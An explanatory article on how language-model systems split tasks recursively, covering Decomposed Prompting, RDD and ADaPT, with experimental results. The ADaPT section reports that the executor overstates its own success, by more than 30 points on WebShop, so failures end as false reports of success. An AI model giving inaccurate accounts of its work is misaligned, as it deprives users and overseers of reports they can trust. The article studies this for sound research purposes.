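# How language models split tasks recursively, and the limits of splitting on demand

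## What it means to split a task recursively

Recursive task decomposition is a way for a computer system to do a job that is too big or difficult to do in one go. The system splits the job into smaller ones and applies the same procedure to each, until it can do every remaining piece directly. Programmers have written recursive procedures for decades. Since about 2022, researchers have built them around large language models, which are programs that read a passage of text and write a continuation. A model now often splits the job as well as doing the pieces.

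For example, an agent (a language model that can take actions and read their results) might have to put a clean mug on a desk in an unfamiliar house. *ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) takes this task from ALFWorld, a text game that simulates a home. The model writes a command, and the game returns a line of text describing the result.

Suppose an agent has to put a clean mug on a desk. Without a separate plan to keep it on course, it picks an action, reads the result and picks the next one. If the mug is hard to find, the transcript is already long when the agent finds it, and it still has to wash the mug. A fixed plan divides the task into three steps: find a mug, clean it and put it on the desk. But nobody knows in advance how hard the search will be, and if it fails, the other two steps are useless. Under recursive splitting, the system breaks up the step that failed, in this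 case into looking on the countertop or looking in the cabinet. Once the agent finds a mug in either place, it resumes the original plan.

The *planner* is the model call that proposes subtasks, and the *executor* is the model call or agent that tries to carry out a task directly. Both can be the same model under different instructions. An ordinary program, the *controller*, calls them and passes results between them. A task is *atomic* if the system carries it out without further splitting. Whether a task is atomic depends on the executor, since a strong one may manage "find a clean mug" in one go, while a weak one needs finding and cleaning to be separate subtasks. *Aggregation* means combining the results of subtasks into the result of their parent task. For the mug, this takes only simple logic, since all three steps of the plan must succeed but one successful search is enough. The *context*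 is the text that a model call can read when it answers.

### Same-form and hierarchical splitting

Merge sort, a standard way of putting a list in order, is a clear example of recursion. To sort 1,024 names alphabetically, the program splits the list into two lists of 512, sorts each the same way, and merges them by repeatedly taking the earlier of the two names at the front. After ten rounds of halving, each list holds one name and needs no sorting. This is *same-form splitting*, in which each subtask is a smaller instance of the original problem. The problem itself determines when to stop splitting and how to combine the results.

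The survey *Understanding the planning of LLM agents* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares the way agents split tasks to this "divide and conquer" family of algorithms. The comparison is imperfect, because searching, washing and placing are different kinds of work. Splitting a task into unlike parts is *hierarchical splitting*. The procedure can still be recursive, because the system treats each part as a new task to do or to split. But nothing guarantees that a part is easier than the whole. "Find a mug" may be nearly as hard as the whole chore, and the system needs a way to discover that.

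### Older methods

Recursive splitting in AI is much older than language models. The first hierarchical task network planner, NOAH, dates from 1975. Georgievski and Aiello (2014), in *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, distinguish primitive tasks, which the system can execute, from compound tasks, which it must decompose. A "method" pairs a compound task with a network of subtasks that can replace it, and the planner keeps substituting until only primitive tasks remain. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) still uses essentially this definition. The drawback is that people traditionally write the methods by hand. The International Planning Competition disqualified one well-known planner, SHOP, in 2000 because flaws in its hand-written knowledge led to plans that did not solve the problems. A language model can propose a split for a task that nobody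 has written a method for, but there is no guarantee that the split is good.

Chain-of-thought prompting puts the steps inside a single answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed models a few examples with the intermediate reasoning written out, and the models then wrote out their own reasoning. One question was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. With ordinary prompting the model answered 27, but with chain-of-thought prompting it subtracted 20, added 6 and got 9. The content of the steps mattered. When the researchers had a model print a row of dots instead, which gave it extra computation but no reasoning in words, it did about as well as with ordinary prompting.

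Least-to-most prompting separates splitting a task from solving it. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) had a model list the subproblems, then solve them in order with access to the earlier answers. In one test, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a list. The prompt contained a two-word list solved directly and a three-word list that reused the two-word answer, which gave the model a base case and a recursive step, as in same-form splitting. On twelve-word lists, the method scored 74%, against about 32% for chain-of-thought prompting. In most of the remaining errors, the model dropped or duplicated a letter while joining, which is a failure of aggregation. Very few errors were wrong letters.

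*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that alternates between a thought, an action such as a Wikipedia search, and an observation of the result. Its context at step t is cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), the sequence of all its observations (o) and actions (a) so far. A thought is added to the context but changes nothing in the outside world. Some thoughts break the goal into parts, so a ReAct agent, like the single agent looking for the mug, does split its task, but all the parts share one growing transcript. When Yao and colleagues examined a sample of wrong answers to questions that draw on several Wikipedia passages, they attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, a category that included agents stuck repeating earlier thoughts and actions.

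Plan-and-execute agents write the plan first, then hand its steps to an executor. In the basic version, the plan never changes. HuggingGPT, a plan-first system in the survey by Huang and colleagues, has a language model list the subtasks and their dependencies and choose a specialised model for each, such as one that recognises objects or transcribes speech. Each executor gets a simpler job with a shorter history.

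The idea also appears in research on supervising AI. In iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, a person answers a hard question by giving parts of it to copies of an AI assistant, and the assistant is then trained to reproduce the combined answer. In 2021 researchers at OpenAI trained models to summarise books by summarising short passages and then the summaries themselves, so that people could judge a piece of the work without reading the whole book.

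### When a system decides to split

There are three moments at which a system can make this decision: before any work, after a failed attempt, or continuously while it works.

Splitting a task before starting any work, or *plan-first splitting*, keeps the subtasks closely tied to the original task. Huang and colleagues think this lowers the risk that the model forgets what it was asked to do. The weakness, as in the mug example, is that a single error can make the task fail unless the designers add a way to revise the plan.

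In *on-demand splitting*, also called as-needed decomposition, the executor first tries the whole task, and the planner splits it only if that attempt fails. ADaPT works this way. Easy tasks then need no planning, and nobody has to guess in advance how hard the mug will be to find. But the planner can step in only if the failure is detected. ADaPT relies on *self-judged success*, the executor's own report that it has finished, so if the executor wrongly reports that a clean mug is on the desk, the task is never split.

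ReAct agents split continuously, choosing one or two subtasks at a time based on what has just happened. Huang and colleagues credit this approach with better fault tolerance, but warn that the model can drift away from its goal over a long transcript. Continuous splitting can also use an explicit tree of tasks. *Beyond Outlining* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a writing system that carries out each piece as soon as it is ready and plans the later pieces afterwards, without waiting for a failure. Each subtask is labelled with its *task type* (retrieval, reasoning or composition), which guides any further splitting. Xiong and colleagues object that ADaPT, though flexible, has no way to combine operations as different as retrieval and reasoning.

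### Why split at all

One reason is that models tend to answer worse when they have more to read. In *Context Rot* (2025), a report from the database vendor Chroma, 18 models became less reliable as inputs grew, even on simple tasks. Newer models have the same problem. *ATLAS* (2026) covers 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens (words or parts of words). Most declined gradually up to 128,000 tokens, and some dropped sharply beyond that. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, lost 12 points between 128,000 and 256,000. In *LEAPS* (2026), which covers 30 models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, longer inputs made models worse at tracking changing states and learning patterns.

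Researchers disagree about why this happens, and the answer affects what splitting can achieve. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put filler between the evidence and the question. With 30,000 tokens of input, a small Llama model could still recite the evidence word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy at solving them fell by 24.2%. Performance also fell when the filler was blank space or was masked so that the model could not attend to it. They concluded that length itself does harm. The results varied among larger models. With blank filler, GPT-4o lost nothing on simple sums, while Claude 3.5 lost as much as 67.6 points on the multiple-choice problems.

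*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) identifies competing content as the cause instead. In a lookup task, four of five models kept at least 97% accuracy with up to 4,000 tokens of neutral filler, but a few sentences contradicting the evidence removed most of the accuracy. The paper's results also cast doubt on masking as a test of length, because masking the filler at 32,000 tokens lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. If competition is the main problem, splitting helps to the extent that it keeps misleading material out of each call, and dividing a long text arbitrarily will help less. Removing too much context can also do harm. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), limiting the context made agents worse, which suggested that the number of steps caused their decline.

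The number of steps matters because errors compound. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and nothing corrects a mistake, then t dependent steps all succeed with probability pᵗ. A hundred steps all succeed about 37% of the time at 99% reliability per step, and about 90% of the time at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves this formula for the number of steps, showing that the longest task a model completes with success rate s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a success rate of one half, that is 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%.

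Real models don't fit these assumptions. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total, one word per turn. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were free of mistakes. The researchers also planted errors in the transcript and showed that models made more mistakes after reading their own mistakes. Models trained to reason at length before answering mostly did not show this effect, and GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. Errors can also be very uneven. In the puzzles of *LEAD* (2026), they cluster on a few hard steps, which an average error rate per step does not show.

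It is less clear how well the formula describes practical work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that agents' results on a set of research-engineering tasks fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. At such a constant rate, an agent that completed half of the one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of the two-hour ones. But in 2026 Ord concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that plotting success rates against task length cannot establish this, because a mixture of easier and harder tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same apparent decline.

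Splitting a task does not by itself make it more likely to succeed. If the hundred steps are divided into ten subtasks of ten steps, each subtask succeeds about 90% of the time, so all ten together succeed 37% of the time, as before. Splitting helps by giving the system more places to check its work. If a perfect check follows each subtask and the system retries any failed subtask once, the whole task succeeds about 91% of the time, compared with about 60% for one check and one retry of the undivided task. If the check never reports a failure, the success rate is still 37%. A system can also vote among several attempts at each step. Starting each subtask with a fresh context may help too, since Sinha and colleagues found that removing the earlier transcript reduced the tendency of mistakes to lead to more mistakes.

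### Counting depth

The simplest measure of depth is the number of levels of subtasks below the original task, but papers start counting from different numbers. In ADaPT, a maximum depth of 1 means the executor works alone and nothing splits, so a maximum of 3 allows two levels of subtasks. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) starts at 0, where the system makes no sub-calls. At depth 1 the system can call an ordinary language model on parts of its input, and those calls can make further calls only from depth 2. ADaPT with a maximum depth of 2 and a recursive language model with a maximum depth of 1 therefore both allow only one level of subtasks.

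## Decomposed Prompting: recursion written by hand

A person can make a language model work recursively by writing out the recursion for it, much as a programmer writes a recursive function. *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) did this with prompts for GPT-3 to address a weakness of chain-of-thought prompting. Each worked example in a chain-of-thought prompt has to teach the model both how to break up the task and how to do every step, and a handful of examples may be too few for the harder steps. For example, GPT-3 did not learn to find the third letter of a word from examples of joining such letters together.

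Khot and colleagues' solution was to give each kind of step its own prompt. The planner, which they call the decomposer, is a model whose prompt contains only examples of splitting. The executors, called *sub-task handlers*, each do one kind of job. A handler can be a language model with its own worked examples, an ordinary program such as a search engine, or another decomposer with handlers of its own. They compare the handlers to a software library, because a person can test each handler alone, replace it with a better one or use it in several tasks.

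### How the program runs

The decomposer writes a short program, one step at a time. In the paper's notation, lightly adapted, a finished program is

P = ((f₁, Q₁, A₁), (f₂, Q₂, A₂), …, (fₘ, Qₘ, Aₘ))

where fᵢ is the handler for step i, Qᵢ is the sub-question and Aᵢ is the handler's answer. The last answer, Aₘ, is the answer to the original question.

Suppose the task is to join the first letters of the words in "Jack Ryan" with a space. The decomposer names the "split" handler and writes the sub-question "What are the words in 'Jack Ryan'?" The controller sends the question to that handler and adds the resulting list of two words to the decomposer's context. The decomposer then names the letter-finding handler and writes a question asking for a word's first letter, with an instruction to repeat it for each word in the list. The controller sends the handler both questions and collects "J"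 and "R". A "merge" handler joins them with a space, the decomposer writes a marker that ends the program, and the controller returns "J R".

The decomposer receives each answer before it writes the next step, whereas in least-to-most prompting the model lists all the subproblems at the start. It also leaves finding letters to a separate handler. This task was hard for text-davinci-002, the version of GPT-3 used in most of the experiments, so Khot and colleagues split the handler again. The handler first lists the letters of the word with their positions, then picks the right entry. This is hierarchical splitting, since listing and picking are different jobs.

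### Reversing a list

For same-form splitting, the decomposer names itself as a handler. Khot and colleagues demonstrate this on reversing a list of words. If a list consists of a left part L and a right part R, then

reverse(L + R) = reverse(R) + reverse(L)

where the plus sign means putting one list after the other. Their prompt applies this rule to any list of four or more items and stops at lists of three or fewer. For the list "newspaper, glasses, laptop, bottle", the program has seven steps:

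| Step | Handler | Input | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | extract | first half of the numbered list | 1. newspaper, 2. glasses |
| 2 | extract | second half of the numbered list | 3. laptop, 4. bottle |
| 3 | remove numbers | answer 1 | newspaper, glasses |
| 4 | remove numbers | answer 2 | laptop, bottle |
| 5 | reverse | answer 3 | glasses, newspaper |
| 6 | reverse | answer 4 | bottle, laptop |
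| 7 | join | answer 6, then answer 5 | bottle, laptop, glasses, newspaper |

The numbers help the model count to the middle of the list. Steps 5 and 6 are the recursive calls. Each starts a fresh copy of the whole procedure. Because its list has only two items, the copy passes it to an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, where the model labels the items "first" and "second" and lists them in reverse. Step 7 joins the two results in swapped order, which completes the reversal.

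A list of ten items becomes two lists of five, and each of those becomes a list of two and a list of three. The model therefore never has to reverse more than three items directly, however long the original list. It still has to copy the halves of the full list correctly, even though the examples of splitting in the prompt only go up to five items. Recursion replaces reversing, which the model did badly on long lists, with counting and copying, so some of the difficulty of a long list remains.

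When a list is reversed by halving, the depth of the recursion grows with the logarithm of the list's length. Khot and colleagues give this as the number of model calls, but both halves need a call, so the total grows roughly in proportion to the length. They also tried setting aside the first item, reversing the rest and putting the first item at the end. For ten items this takes more calls and seven levels of subtasks instead of two, but it was more accurate on the longer lists. A shallow tree is easier to run in parallel, but it isn't necessarily more reliable.

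### Tests on letters, lists and invented films

The reversal experiment used text-davinci-001, a weaker version of GPT-3. All the prompts contained the same three examples, with 3 to 5 items each, and the test lists had 4, 6, 8 or 10 items. The ordinary chain-of-thought prompt did not generalize to longer lists at all. With recursion, the weaker model performed almost as well as text-davinci-002, which could already do the task.

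As a control, Khot and colleagues wrote the same steps out in one long chain-of-thought prompt. This failed, which suggests that the steps alone were not what helped. They attribute the failure to the prompt becoming too long and convoluted when the model could not hand parts of the work to a separate call. The examples in the prompt may also have contributed. None of them has a half that itself needs splitting, so for a list of eight or ten items the model would have had to work out the second level of splitting on its own. In the recursive version, the controller supplies that level automatically.

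The letter-joining test compared the same kinds of prompt on text-davinci-002. The examples used strings of three words and asked for the first, fourth or last letters, while the test asked for the third letter of each word in longer strings. Decomposed Prompting's accuracy stayed close to 100% as the number of words grew, while chain-of-thought prompting's dropped noticeably. Writing all the steps out in one prompt again did worse than using separate handlers. Decomposed Prompting's few errors occurred inside the handlers. In one, the letters of "Nancy" were correctly numbered, but the model still gave "c" as the third.

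CommaQA, the third test, consists of questions about invented people, films and awards, so a model cannot answer from memory. One question is which awards went to films produced by people born in 1910. The decomposer first asks who was born that year, then which films each person produced, then which awards each film won. Only the question-answering handlers read the passage containing the facts. Omitting it from the decomposer's prompt left room for more worked examples at a time when GPT-3 could process only 2,049 tokens. Decomposed Prompting beat chain-of-thought prompting whether one handler answered every sub-question or three handlers each answered a different type, though three did slightly better. It also did better on questions that combined relations in new ways. Chain-of-thought prompting lost accuracy on these, while the decomposed versions gained a little because the relations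 happened to be easier.

A smaller experiment shows how much accuracy can depend on a simple handler. A program had been extracting the final answers to arithmetic problems by looking for a fixed phrase, but the model did not always write the phrase, so the program missed some answers that the model had worked out correctly. When Khot and colleagues had GPT-3 extract the answers instead, accuracy rose from 78% to 95% on the MultiArith problem set and from 36% to 50.6% on GSM8K.

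### Search as a handler

The last set of experiments combined retrieval with question answering. To find the country where Lost Gravity, a roller coaster, was manufactured, the decomposer first generates a sub-question about which company made it. A handler sends that sub-question to Elasticsearch, a search engine, and a language model uses the retrieved paragraphs to answer "Mack Rides". The next sub-question is which country Mack Rides is from. A final handler then receives the original question and all the retrieved paragraphs, and answers "Germany". The second search would have been hard to write in advance, because the company's name is not in the original question.

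Khot and colleagues tested this on 300 questions from each of three datasets, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and HotpotQA. Codex (a GPT-3 model that accepts longer inputs) and the smaller Flan-T5 models answered the questions. A GPT-3-sized model always split the questions, because the smaller models could not reliably produce the required format. One baseline answered from memory, and the other searched once, using the whole question. With the two main models, Codex and the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5, splitting beat the single search on every dataset, except that the two methods were about equal on HotpotQA with Codex. With splitting, that Flan-T5 model also scored comparably to systems that used only Codex.

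Searching more than once did help on HotpotQA, even though splitting the question the way Khot and colleagues had chosen did not. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (2022), a follow-up with some of the same authors, describes a system that searches again after each sentence of its reasoning, with no separate sub-questions. With the same Codex model, it beat a single search by 7.1 points on HotpotQA and 13.2 points on 2WikiMultihopQA, measured in F1, which scores how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. It also scored higher than the published figures for Decomposed Prompting, at 68.0 against 59.3 on 2WikiMultihopQA, but the comparison is rough because the two systems differed in other ways.

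A recursive system could already mix different kinds of work in 2022. The handler name in each step acts as a task type, much like the labels Xiong and colleagues later gave subtasks in their writing system. The two systems differ in who decides what the types are and how they fit together.

### What people had to write

In Decomposed Prompting, people decide nearly everything about how a task is split. They choose the handlers for each task, write the handlers' examples and work out the pattern of splitting. For list reversal, they also decide that lists of three are short enough to reverse without splitting. The published code, Allen Institute for AI's *DecomP*, has separate configurations for reversing lists, joining letters and answering CommaQA questions. Even the short list-reversal prompt contains a mistake. One worked example describes the second half of its four-item list as ending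 in "glasses", although it ends in "bottle".

This is a milder form of the old problem with hierarchical task networks, whose methods people wrote by hand. A language model can apply a pattern to questions its writers never saw, and a few examples are quicker to write than a formal method. But the system doesn't adapt when a handler fails. After the mistake with "Nancy", the controller passed the "c" along to be joined with the other letters. It had no way to detect the error, try again or split that step further. ADaPT addresses this gap by splitting a step after a reported failure.

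Fixed splitting also doesn't adapt to how capable the executor is. A limit of three items suited text-davinci-001, but text-davinci-002 could reverse all the test lists without splitting them. Someone would have to change the prompt to take advantage of the better model.

### Splitting without task-specific prompts

In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025) tried to remove much of this handwork. Their system, RDD, uses the same three operations for every task. First, the model either splits the problem or declares it a "unit problem", one that needs no further splitting. Then it solves the unit problems, and finally it merges their solutions, level by level, into an answer to the original problem. The worked examples for these operations can come from other tasks, such as arithmetic, coding and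 general knowledge, so nobody has to write new ones.

One subproblem can depend on the answer to another. Suppose the task is to replace each word in "tea, coffee, milk" with its length and reverse the result. The model can write the first subproblem, labeled P-1, as "replace each word with its length" and the second as "reverse {P-1}". The controller waits for the answer to P-1, "3, 6, 4", and inserts it into the second subproblem, which gives the final answer, "4, 6, 3". Subproblems that don't depend on each other can run at the same time. When the model splits a problem, it sees only that problem and not the ones above it, so every subproblem has to contain all the data and instructions it needs.

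Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues expected splitting to pay off only above a certain size. Let φᵤ(n) be the probability that the model directly solves a problem of size n, and let φ_d(n) and φₘ(n) be the probabilities that it splits and merges correctly. If it splits the problem once, into equal halves, and errors are independent, the chance of success is

φ_d(n) × φᵤ(n/2)² × φₘ(n)

For a short list, φᵤ(n) is already close to 1, and splitting adds two more steps that can go wrong. Splitting a longer list doesn't help either if the risk of error per word stays the same, as with the hundred steps divided into ten subtasks. It helps only if that risk rises as the list grows, or if merging gives the model a chance to correct mistakes.

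The tests used Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 100 problems at each size. They compared RDD with chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting, where the model made several attempts with each method and chose the most consistent answer. In the first task, the model joined the letters at a given position in each word of a list of 5 to 90 words. When all the prompts contained examples of the task itself, RDD overtook least-to-most prompting between 20 and 50 words. With generic examples, it overtook chain-of-thought prompting between 10 and 20 words. In the second task, the model replaced words with their lengths and reversed the list, and the crossover came between 5 and 7 words.

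Above the crossover RDD was better than the alternatives, but it was not always good. These are its success rates on the letter task, with the accuracy of two of its steps in the generic version:

| Words in list | Task-specific examples | Generic examples | Generic: solving unit problems | Generic: merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 93% | 97% | 96% |
| 10 | 91% | 85% | 93% | 99% |
| 20 | 85% | 71% | 92% | 96% |
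| 50 | 80% | 42% | 92% | 93% |
| 70 | 84% | 28% | 93% | 85% |
| 90 | 45% | 11% | 90% | 81% |

In the generic version, the model split every problem correctly but made mistakes in solving and merging, where its accuracy per step was 90% and 81%. Each 90-word list took about 26 calls, so most lists had at least one mistake. Merging also got worse as the lists grew, probably because the last merge has to reproduce the whole answer, and splitting was supposed to avoid such long outputs. The gap between the two versions is not entirely due to the examples, since the task-specific version also solved its unit problems with least-to-most prompting, while the generic one used chain-of-thought.

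The other methods in the comparison had a fairly generous amount of computation. At 90 words in the generic test, chain-of-thought prompting with several attempts used nearly twice as much as RDD by the paper's formula, which counts each output token three times. It took 21.3 hours, compared with 5.8 for RDD. In the task-specific test, least-to-most prompting took 310 hours, compared with 10.5 for RDD, even though it ran on newer chips. In the version Zhou and colleagues designed, the model works through sublists of two words, then three, and so on. For a 90-word list, those sublists contain a total of 4,094 words.

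It is less clear how general the generic examples are. They leave out letter joining, but one of them splits a list of 32 words into three shorter lists and looks for the longest word in each. A model given this example has to change little to split another list of words for another purpose. The results show that a pattern of splitting can carry over between similar tasks, but they are weaker evidence that the model could invent a pattern for an unfamiliar kind of problem.

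RDD let the model choose the base case instead of a person, but the model also judged poorly when to stop splitting short lists and chose a base case that was too small. With generic examples, RDD made four calls for every five-word list, when two would have been enough to declare the list a unit problem and solve it. These lists were below the crossover, so the extra calls made success less likely.

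RDD has one way to recover from errors. The merging prompt tells the model that it may correct mistakes in the partial solutions. In one example from the paper, the model left the data out of a subproblem, which also spoiled the next subproblem, but the final merge still produced the right answer. In another, the model solved one unit problem incorrectly and the merge carried the error into the final answer. The algorithm does not retry a bad partial solution or split its subproblem further, so any error that the model doesn't correct while merging stays in the result.

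## ADaPT: splitting a task only after an attempt fails

Decomposed Prompting splits a list of four words even when the model could have reversed it in one step. In ADaPT (As-Needed Decomposition and Planning), the executor first tries the whole task, and the planner splits it only if that attempt fails. Prasad and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on Decomposed Prompting, designed ADaPT for agents that act in an environment and read the results.

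### The algorithm

The controller is a short recursive function. It takes a task and the current depth, which is 1 for the original task, and returns true or false.

1. If the depth exceeds the maximum, return false.
2. Otherwise, run the executor on the task.
3. If the executor reports success, return true.
4. If not, ask the planner for subtasks and a logical rule for combining their results.
5. Call this same function on each subtask, with the depth increased by one.
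6. Apply the rule to the results and return the answer.

The executor in step 2 is a ReAct agent. Its prompt contains demonstrations of the environment's basic actions, such as heating an egg or putting a tomato in a cabinet, and instructions to write "task completed" when it has succeeded and "task failed" when it cannot go on. The agent is limited to 15 or 20 steps, so if it gets stuck in a loop, it stops without reporting success. The environments in the experiments can all score a finished task, but the controller does not see the scores, so step 3 depends on the executor's report.

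In step 4, the planner usually writes three to five subtasks. Prasad and colleagues wanted short plans because a detailed plan for an unexplored house would rest on guesses about where things are. The planner joins the subtasks with AND if all must succeed in order, or with OR if one success is enough. Under OR, the controller tries the next subtask only if the earlier ones have failed. The planner can also mix AND and OR, and an ordinary parser then breaks the expression into nested groups.

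The depth limit in step 1 ensures that the process ends. With a maximum depth of 3, the system attempts each subtask of a subtask once and cannot split it further.

### Finding the mug

In the mug task with a maximum depth of 3, the executor first tries to put a clean mug on the desk by itself, but runs out of steps before it finds a mug. The planner then proposes the same three steps as before (find, clean and put on the desk), joined by AND.

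The controller calls itself on the first of these at depth 2. The executor tries to find a mug and fails again, so the planner splits the search into three subtasks joined by OR: look on the countertop, in the cabinet or in a drawer. At depth 3, the executor finds nothing on the countertop but finds a mug in the cabinet. One success is enough, so the controller skips the drawer and returns true for the whole search. Back at depth 2, the executor cleans the mug and puts it on the desk, each at the first attempt, which completes the original task.

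This takes six runs of the executor, three of which fail. (As the algorithm is written, the failed look at the countertop also triggers a plan, but its subtasks are at depth 4 and return false without an attempt.)

The planner's prompt also helps it a lot. ALFWorld has six types of task, and the prompt contains a worked plan for five of them, all involving a mug. Another example shows how to split "find and take mug" by location. For most tasks, the planner only has to substitute the right object and places. The prompt has no worked plan for the remaining type, in which the agent has to move two objects. Results on that type are better evidence that the model can plan beyond its examples, because ADaPT's success rate was more than four times that of any baseline, none of which reached 12%.

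### What the controller passes on

Each executor run starts with a fresh context, so the controller has to supply any information it needs from earlier runs. In ALFWorld, the controller passes on the last successful action. For example, an executor assigned to clean the mug receives the information that the previous one took a mug from the cabinet. The controller passes on nothing from failed attempts, so an executor sent to search the cabinet has no record of whether the first attempt already looked there.

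WebShop is a simulated online store with 1.18 million real products, where the agent has to buy an item that matches a request. The planner receives the current page and a list of the tasks that have failed, but not the reasons they failed. Once an executor finds a matching product, the controller gives the product's ID to later executors.

The third environment, TextCraft, is a text game that Prasad and colleagues built from Minecraft's crafting recipes. The agent can get raw materials, craft items and check its inventory, and the executor receives that inventory. To make a beehive, for example, the agent needs planks and honeycomb, and it may have to craft the planks from logs. Each task comes with the necessary recipes and up to ten irrelevant ones. The planner may use only one recipe per plan, so each split covers one level of ingredients. This is close to same-form splitting, since obtaining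 an ingredient is a smaller version of obtaining the final item. The executor can sometimes manage a level without a plan. In one run, it had to fetch diorite, which was not available directly, so it crafted some.

In all three environments, the controller gives the executor a subtask without the plan it came from. The ALFWorld planner is told to write steps that name the object and make sense on their own, which partly makes up for the missing plan.

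### Results with GPT-3.5

Prasad and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for the main experiments and ran each one only once because of the cost. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 43.3 | 32 | 19 |
| Fixed plan | 43.3 | 17 | 27 |
| Repeated attempts with ReAct | 47.8 | 30 | 15 |
| Reflexion | 57.5 | 35 | 32 |
| ADaPT | 71.6 | 44 | 52 |

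Reflexion is an agent that writes notes on what went wrong and then retries the whole task. The test sets had 134 tasks in ALFWorld, 100 in WebShop and 200 in TextCraft. ADaPT therefore made only 12 more successful purchases than ReAct on WebShop, a difference that could plausibly be chance. Its gains on ALFWorld and TextCraft are too large to plausibly be chance.

Simply trying again helped little, even though Prasad and colleagues counted the best of the repeated attempts. A fixed plan didn't help on ALFWorld, and on WebShop it was much worse than no plan. ADaPT made about as many model calls as Reflexion and the repeated attempts, so its advantage over them didn't come from calling the model far more often. ReAct and the fixed plan had a similar allowance but often used less of it, which makes Reflexion the fairer comparison. ADaPT beat Reflexion by 14.1 points on ALFWorld, 9 on WebShop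 and 20 on TextCraft.

Success rose in all three environments as the maximum depth went from 1 to 2 to 3. In TextCraft, where the recipe determines how many levels of crafting a task needs, it is possible to check whether ADaPT splits more when a task is harder:

| Levels in recipe | ReAct | ADaPT | Average depth ADaPT used in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.9% | 78.2% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.8% | 38.7% | 2.8 |

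The executor alone could hardly make anything with a three-level recipe. Splitting let ADaPT complete more than a third of these tasks, but its success rate still halved when recipes had one extra level.

ADaPT also adjusts to the executor's ability. When Prasad and colleagues removed the complete worked tasks from the ALFWorld executor's prompt and left only the basic actions, the executor succeeded 3.3% of the time by itself and 41.7% with ADaPT. With a separate prompt for each type of household task, it succeeded 56.7% of the time by itself and 79.8% with ADaPT. The gain was smaller because the better executor failed less often by itself. The planner and executor can also be different models. LLaMA-2-70B, an open-weight model, completed 20.4% of ALFWorld development tasks alone and 43.3% with GPT-3.5 as the planner.

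### Failures that the executor misses

The weak point of on-demand splitting is step 3 of the algorithm, where a false report of success ends the work. Prasad and colleagues compared the model's self-reported success rate with the environment's score. The model overestimated its success slightly on ALFWorld and TextCraft but by more than 30 points on WebShop, so ADaPT stopped there in many cases when it should have kept splitting.

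If that gap applies to the WebShop runs in the results table, where 44 of 100 purchases were right, ADaPT would have reported success at least 74 times. It would have reported more than half of its 56 failures as successes.

The environments differ in how much feedback they give. When an agent cleans a lettuce in ALFWorld, the game confirms it. In TextCraft, a request for an unavailable item returns "Could not find", and the inventory shows whether the agent has the item it was meant to make. In both, the executor can judge its success by reading a line of text. In WebShop, the reply after a purchase is "You have clicked buy now", whatever the agent bought. The executor has to interpret the product description to judge whether it bought the right product. In one example from the prompts, the task is to buy a natural deodorant, and the model has to decide that organic ingredients count as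 natural.

Buying something roughly right on WebShop is also easy. Prasad and colleagues tested a simple program that typed the request into the search box and bought the first result. It fully met the request only 24% of the time, but its average score, which gives credit for partial matches, was 58.3, compared with 42.1 for ReAct. An executor can easily judge such a partial match a success.

As a further safeguard in ALFWorld, the examples in the executor's prompt begin by checking the starting conditions, such as whether the agent is carrying the egg it has to heat. If an earlier executor wrongly reported taking the egg, this check should catch the error. But the controller would then have the planner split "heat the egg", when the agent needs to go back and find an egg.

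### A worked example

An invented example shows how much depends on noticing failure. Suppose the executor completes a task directly with probability 0.4. When it fails, it recognizes the failure with probability r. The planner then splits the task into three subtasks, each of which succeeds with probability 0.8. All three have to succeed, and the probability of that is 0.8³ = 0.512. The probability of completing the task is therefore

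0.4 + 0.6 × r × 0.512

The first term covers direct successes. The second covers attempts that fail, are recognized as failures and then succeed in parts.

If the executor detects every failure (r = 1), the overall success rate is 0.71. If it detects half of them, the rate falls to 0.55, and if it detects none, the rate is 0.4, the same as without a planner. At r = 0.5, the rate would reach only 0.70 even if every subtask succeeded, so better execution of the subtasks cannot fully make up for missed failures.

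Plan-first splitting, which always splits before trying, would succeed on this task with probability 0.512. By the formula, on-demand splitting does better only if r is above about 0.36. If the executor detects its failures less often than that, it would be better to split every time.

The example assumes that the executor never reports failure after succeeding, that the plan is correct, and that a failed attempt leaves the environment unchanged. It also assumes that the subtasks succeed independently and that the 0.8 figure already includes any further splitting. Finally, it assumes that 0.8 holds for the tasks the executor has just failed, which in practice are probably the harder ones.

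### How well current agents judge their work

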